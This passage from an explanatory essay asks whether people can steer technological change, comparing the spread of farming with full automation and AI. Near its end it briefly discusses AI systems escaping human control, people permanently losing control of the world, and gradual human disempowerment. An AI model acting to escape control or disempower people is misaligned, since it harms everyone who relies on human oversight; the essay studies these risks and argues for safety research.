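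He also thinks Graeber and Wengrow overstate how many early cities did without rulers. He finds one solid case of a large city without clear signs of highly centralized authority, Teotihuacan, and even there nobody knows who governed. He notes that nearly all the other supposedly egalitarian cities failed and that nothing comparable replaced them.

Scheidel has the stronger argument about farming itself. A band in California could refuse to plant for thousands of years, but it couldn't keep other people from planting, and European settlers and their governments eventually took its land. Dafoe has suggested that determinists and their critics can both be right at different scales, which fits here. On a small scale, people argued, experimented and changed their minds, but over ten thousand years farming spread to nearly all the land that could support it. Still, a pattern that holds for most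 of humanity doesn't mean that no choice within it mattered, and several of the choices Graeber and Wengrow describe lasted longer than any modern constitution has.

### Would foresight have helped?

The Neolithic case has a weakness as evidence because foragers lacked both foresight and any means of coordinating across a continent. Either could explain why they failed to steer the change to farming, and the historical record contains no comparison group of foragers who saw the future clearly and tried to prevent it.

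Economists have two kinds of explanation for why early farmers were badly fed, and the farmers' stunted skeletons are consistent with both. Rowthorn and Seabright note that most explanations rely on consequences that nobody intended or expected, such as disease in crowded villages or population growth that used up the extra food. If those explanations are right, people who had known the consequences might have refused to farm. In Rowthorn and Seabright's own model, knowing the consequences makes no difference, because each group does better by farming whatever the others do.

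Garfinkel thinks people would have failed to coordinate even with foresight. The prisoner's dilemma and the arithmetic of the ban both support this. States that hesitated to industrialize are another example. Their rulers could see the new technology at work abroad, but holding back still left their states exposed to colonization.

Foragers who lived near farmers offer another partial test. Bowles and Choi cite archaeologists who say that wild food on the Baltic coasts was so plentiful and reliable that foraging remained a workable alternative to farming. Foragers there could see what farming involved, and some held out for a long time. This preserved their own way of life for a while but had no visible effect on the spread of farming elsewhere, as Garfinkel would predict. The test is only partial because seeing how their neighbors farmed did not mean foreseeing long-term results such as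 empires.

No archaeological evidence shows people with foresight trying to coordinate and failing. That part of the argument comes from theory, and the theory mostly concerns an outright ban on farming, which is the hardest kind of steering. People who knew what was coming might have tried to shape farming instead, for example by keeping land in common or forbidding anyone to inherit large stores of grain. Such rules don't require every group on Earth to give up a more productive way of living. They would still be vulnerable to competition if equal societies were weaker than unequal ones, but that claim needs its own evidence.

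Even a band that knew exactly what farming would lead to might still have decided to plant, because the worst harms were thousands of years away.

### Autocracy and slavery

Farming itself may have been close to inevitable, but the case is weaker for autocracy and slavery.

Wealth is the best-documented example. In a survey of western Eurasia, which Conversable Economist quotes in *Inequality from the Neolithic Era to the Bronze Age* (2024), Samuel Bowles and Mattia Fochesato find that high inequality among Neolithic foragers and farmers was rare and didn't last. Large, enduring differences in wealth appeared only at the end of the period, at least four thousand years after farming began. Bowles and Fochesato suggest that a culture of "aggressive egalitarianism" may have delayed them. If so, farmers who had no writing and no idea what they were preventing limited a major harm for about as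 long as Garfinkel's imaginary ban. The restraint eventually failed, which also supports his point about durability.

Political power varied too. The political scientist David Stasavage, in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), finds that rulers in many farming societies around the world had to get the consent of a council or assembly, a system he calls early democracy. The Huron, who grew maize near the Great Lakes, governed themselves this way. Stasavage thinks rulers needed consent when they couldn't tell how much their people produced and when people could easily leave. Autocracy was more likely where a ruler had officials to measure the harvest and collect a share.

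Early democracies could be far from equal. Tlaxcala, in central Mexico, had no king, but Scheidel points out that 50 to 100 mostly hereditary nobles ran its council. Still, Tlaxcala stayed independent of the neighboring Aztec Empire until the Spanish arrived in 1519, so government by council did not always lead to defeat in war. Slavery also varied between societies, for example between northern Californians and their neighbors up the coast.

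Variation among societies doesn't prove that anyone could steer their development. If Egypt had pharaohs because desert hemmed in its farmers, and the Huron had councils because they could move away into the forest, then geography caused the difference and nobody chose it. The upheaval at Teotihuacan is better evidence of choice, because the city changed course while its surroundings stayed much the same. Taosi in northern China is also better evidence. Graeber and Wengrow think commoners there may have overthrown a segregated upper class around 2000 BC, although Scheidel considers that reading speculative.

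People in those cities could see the hierarchy they were rejecting and had some means of changing it. Garfinkel's forager lived at least eight thousand years earlier and could only have guessed that cities would exist. The forager had almost no influence over whether those cities would have kings, but some of the cities' residents may have had a good deal.

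## Does the argument carry over to AI?

Farming made kings possible, though not every city had one. Garfinkel thinks that full automation, in which machines do nearly all work better or more cheaply than people, could affect democracy in a similar way. In *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), he cites the Neolithic Revolution as evidence that a change in production can change politics, and not always toward greater liberty.

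### Why elites accepted democracy

For about five thousand years after the first states emerged, nearly all of them were dictatorships, and the exceptions were mostly small and weak. Democracy became common only in the last two hundred years. To explain this, Garfinkel draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In their theory, elites resist democracy because it means giving up power and living with policies that ordinary people favor. They accept it when they come to fear those policies less or revolt more. Promises alone won't calm a crowd, because elites could break them once the crowd had gone home, but sharing power makes the promises more believable.

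Industrialization gave elites less reason to fear reform. Before it, they mostly owned land, which is easy to seize and divide among the people who farm it. Dividing up a car factory would probably reduce its output, and the owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also benefit from some of what voters ask for, such as tax-funded schools, because they need educated workers. Industrialization also made refusing reform more dangerous. Workers in crowded cities could organize more easily, states came to depend on mass armies, and unrest did more damage because industry relied on long supply chains.

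Full automation would undo most of this. Strikes would have little effect, and a state that fought with machines would have no conscripts to refuse orders. If machines could also put down protests, revolt would be much less threatening. Elites would also have more to lose from elections. Many people might depend on welfare payments while a few lived on investments, so voters would have strong reasons to demand a large transfer of wealth, which would be simple to carry out. Spending on ordinary people would no longer help the economy grow.

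Garfinkel first put the chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in a proper democracy in a thousand years than today at 80 percent, then lowered it to 65 percent in a later note. By a proper democracy he means one with fairly counted votes and a broad right to vote. The estimate assumes that at least a million people still exist then and largely govern themselves. He bases it mainly on how rare democracy has been in the history of states, and less on the economic theory. He also mentions that automation might help democracy, because very rich elites might mind redistribution less, and machines that count votes and enforce laws could protect elections from meddling.

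The historical record is a weaker guide than it looks, because what it suggests depends on where one starts counting. Many foraging bands made decisions by consensus, so autocracy may be relatively recent in the history of our species. We therefore need to know why political systems rise and fall, as well as how long each has lasted.

### From one country to many

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on democracy, also concludes that automation threatens democracy. But von Knebel doubts that elites gave people the vote mainly because they feared revolt, and notes that democracy has little correlation with a heavily armed citizenry around the world. That is a poor test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, since strikers and crowds can threaten a government without guns. But von Knebel also points out that European states passed most of their universal suffrage laws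 around major wars, when rulers needed soldiers and taxes. In both accounts, rulers shared power with people they needed, and automation would reduce that need.

Foragers couldn't hold out against farming because rival groups put them under pressure. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about democracy instead concerns a bargain within a single country, which could break down even if the country had no rivals. Their argument resembles the Neolithic case only if we also assume that states that kept democracy would fall behind states that gave it up.

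Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that ordinary incentives could erode people's influence over society without a sudden takeover or a single breakthrough in AI. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who helped write the paper, told 80,000 Hours that this could happen even if AI systems faithfully served their operators. For example, a hospital that kept using human surgeons would seem irresponsible once machines were better. Duvenaud says Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He expects states that let people participate meaningfully to be at a disadvantage, partly because citizens who lived on government payments would have the time and motive to campaign constantly for more. According to Wiblin's summary of the August 2025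 conversation, Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent.

It isn't clear that democracy would be such a handicap. In one study that von Knebel cites, countries' GDP per person rose by about 20 percent after they democratized. Automation might remove that advantage without making democracies weaker than their rivals. Two states with equally good machines might be equally powerful even if only one held elections, and then competition would not force the democracy to change. Constant political unrest would be a real disadvantage, but Duvenaud gives no reason to think it would be as decisive as the farmers' advantage in numbers.

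Some people expect ownership to protect them, since the income from machines should flow to the people who own them. Duvenaud replies with the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land, had political connections and could see industrialization happening, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. As far as he knows, they ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, a much milder fate than that of most foragers. He admits he can't rule out that people could go on collecting a small share forever.

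The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the best reply to Duvenaud. He points out that AI systems loyal to particular people would start working on this problem for them, and could warn them about a loss of influence and help them resist it. Duvenaud agrees, but says that even fully loyal assistants might not solve collective action problems, in which each party gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off. He also doubts that governments would let citizens have assistants that were very good at organizing against the government.

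Other replies are less convincing. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, says that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, but Garfinkel and Duvenaud question whether they will. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the fairer complaint that scenarios of gradual decline don't sufficiently explain the social changes they rely on. *Why Democracies Survive*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, analyzes democratic breakdowns between 1920 and 2019 and finds that rich democracies are very likely to last. But this finding applies to countries whose wealth comes from industry rather than from oil or minerals. A fully automated economy might resemble an oil state, because the government's income would not depend on its people's work.

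### Foresight, speed and numbers

People today can at least discuss the effects of full automation before it happens, which foragers could not do with farming. Their predictions may be wrong. Garfinkel remarks that no sensible person a thousand years ago would have predicted the rise of democracy. If the obstacle is competition, good predictions don't remove it. Duvenaud gives the example of a world war that everyone foresees but fails to prevent.

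Change is also much faster now. The people making decisions about AI may live to see the results, while the worst harms of farming fell on people born thousands of years after the first farmers. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that fast change can also weaken competitive pressure, because technology may change again before competition has weeded out practices that put a country at a disadvantage. That could be why so many such practices survive in modern countries. Assadi suggests that heavy restrictions on nuclear power may be one. If technological progress eventually slowed or stopped, competition would again have time to weed them out.

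Far fewer groups would have to agree about AI than about farming, because only a small number of companies and states can build the most advanced AI systems, while there were tens of thousands of forager groups at the end of the ice age. The 100 groups in the earlier illustration had less than a 1 percent chance of keeping their ban on farming, but five equally reliable groups would have about a 78 percent chance. Modern governments may be much less reliable, though. If each of the five had a 1 percent chance per year of breaking an agreement, the chance of keeping it for even 50 years would be about 8 percent.

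### Agreements between states

In the Hear This Idea interview, Garfinkel grants that international coordination may be more feasible now but doubts that it solves the problem. International institutions can't force powerful states to keep their word, because "none of them have tanks." Some agreements, such as the common rules for air traffic, need no enforcement, because a country that abandoned them would only make its own flights less safe. An agreement to give up a useful technology is harder to keep, because each side can gain by cheating, and it would have to last indefinitely. Garfinkel calls this "a bit of a hard push," though he doesn't put the chance at zero.

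Assadi gives some encouraging examples. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, stopped overfishing by drawing lots for fishing spots and moving to a new one each day, a system they enforced themselves. Countries also agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government to make them. Treaties could be stronger if each country deposited a large sum that it would lose by cheating.

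Countries would still need to detect cheating, and technology can also help cheaters. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear warheads honestly but would also accept fakes. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead.

Some coordination on AI already exists. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power under the European Union's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Foragers had no comparable authority above them. The Commission's powers apply to foreign companies that operate in Europe, but they don't bind foreign governments or guarantee that Europe can change AI's lasting effects.

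Leading AI companies can also choose to delay a product for safety reasons, even when they have competitors. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. But the delay was short, and some of the work also made the model more useful to customers, so this example is weak evidence about whether companies or states would give up a valuable technology permanently.

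In the United States, a common objection to limits on AI is that they would let China get ahead. This closely resembles the competitive pressure Garfinkel describes. Such pressure doesn't rule out an agreement, because limits that applied equally to both countries might not put either behind. Each government would still have to trust the other to comply, or have a reliable way to check.

### The exception for AI safety

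Garfinkel is more hopeful about preventing AI systems from getting out of control, because practically everyone wants systems to do what their users intend. A forager group that refused to farm could lose its land to farmers, but a company loses much less by refusing to release an uncontrollable system, since it wouldn't want such a system anyway. If researchers found an easy way to make AI systems safe, or just to identify unsafe ones, developers would use it without making a lasting sacrifice.

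Researchers may or may not find such methods in time, and either outcome could last. If developers release dangerous systems first, everyone could die, or people could permanently lose control of important parts of the world. If researchers find the methods first, people could use safe systems to defend themselves against the occasional unsafe one. So safety research could offer the leverage that Garfinkel found missing from earlier technological revolutions.

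The exception is weaker if safety is expensive or hard to judge. Garfinkel thinks Microsoft's release of a chatbot for its Bing search engine pushed Google's parent company, Alphabet, to rush out its own, even though such chatbots still often made things up. He finds it hard to imagine a company releasing a system it believed had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, but he can imagine one dismissing a speculative risk of 0.25 percent. If developers took 100 independent risks of that size, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 22 percent.

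States might accept larger risks, because falling behind could expose them to military attack. Garfinkel repeats a story, without vouching for the details, that some Manhattan Project physicists saw a small chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The United States still tested the bomb, during World War II.

Safety in this sense also does not determine whose instructions the systems will follow. Dictators want obedient machines too, so better safety methods could prevent a catastrophic accident and still increase the threat to democracy that worries Garfinkel, by giving rulers reliable replacements for soldiers and police.

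### Avoiding war, again and again

Garfinkel thinks people might also be able to prevent a war related to AI but, as in the Cold War, they would have to keep preventing it. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a nuclear war is 1 percent per year. The chance of avoiding one would then be about 37 percent over a century and less than 1 percent over five centuries.

A lasting escape is possible if the risk keeps shrinking fast enough. If the annual risk started at 1 percent and fell by a twentieth each year, the chance of never having a nuclear war would be about 82 percent. Garfinkel thinks that nuclear risk has mostly declined since the Cold War, though unevenly. Peace can also reinforce itself. In an example he borrows from Thomas Schelling, who studied conflict and bargaining, an armed homeowner and an armed burglar meet at night. Each may shoot for fear that the other will. If 30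 seconds pass without a shot, both have less reason to fear an attack. It is much less certain that states would calm down in the same way while AI kept changing their weapons.

### How AI could end the competition

Garfinkel supervised Assadi's paper, which examines what could stop competition from deciding the future. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one that competition has pushed in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among states, or a defensive advantage so strong that groups can safely ignore their rivals. Foragers on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean may have had such an advantage until farmers had ships that could reach them.

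If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these protections, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who puts each of the three terms at 70 percent must accept at least a 34 percent chance of an evolutionary future. To lower that minimum to 5 percent with three equal terms, they would have to be about 63 percent confident that each protection would work, even if the earlier ones had failed. Assadi argues only that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence about the future, and he doesn't defend any particular estimate.

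AI could lead to a world government by making one country far stronger than the rest. By Assadi's figures, industrialization raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. A similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent, roughly the share of China or the United States, to 95 percent. That country might then be able to conquer the others. But if several countries accelerated around the same time, perhaps none would gain a decisive lead.

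AI could also make institutions last much longer. Assadi cites *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, for this claim. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and written instructions never capture everything their authors meant. AI systems need not age or die. People could copy them, correct errors in the copies, and restore an earlier version if a system's goals had drifted. A constitution enforced by such systems might keep its original meaning indefinitely.

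Some writers go further and expect AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by showing one another their code to prove that they will keep their promises. Assadi is skeptical because, if future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand their own workings little better than we understand our brains.

Ending competition would remove the pressure that trapped foragers, but it could also lock in a terrible government. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, warns that a worldwide totalitarian state might be unusually stable. Its rulers would have no freer country to compete with, so they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind. AI that protected the state's institutions from drift would make it even harder to change. Assadi therefore suggests that it may be better to promote coordination among states than a world government.

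Much would depend on when people made their institutions permanent. If they did so while governments still needed workers and soldiers, ordinary people could bargain over the terms. If they waited until after full automation, Garfinkel's argument about democracy implies that most people would have little left to bargain with.
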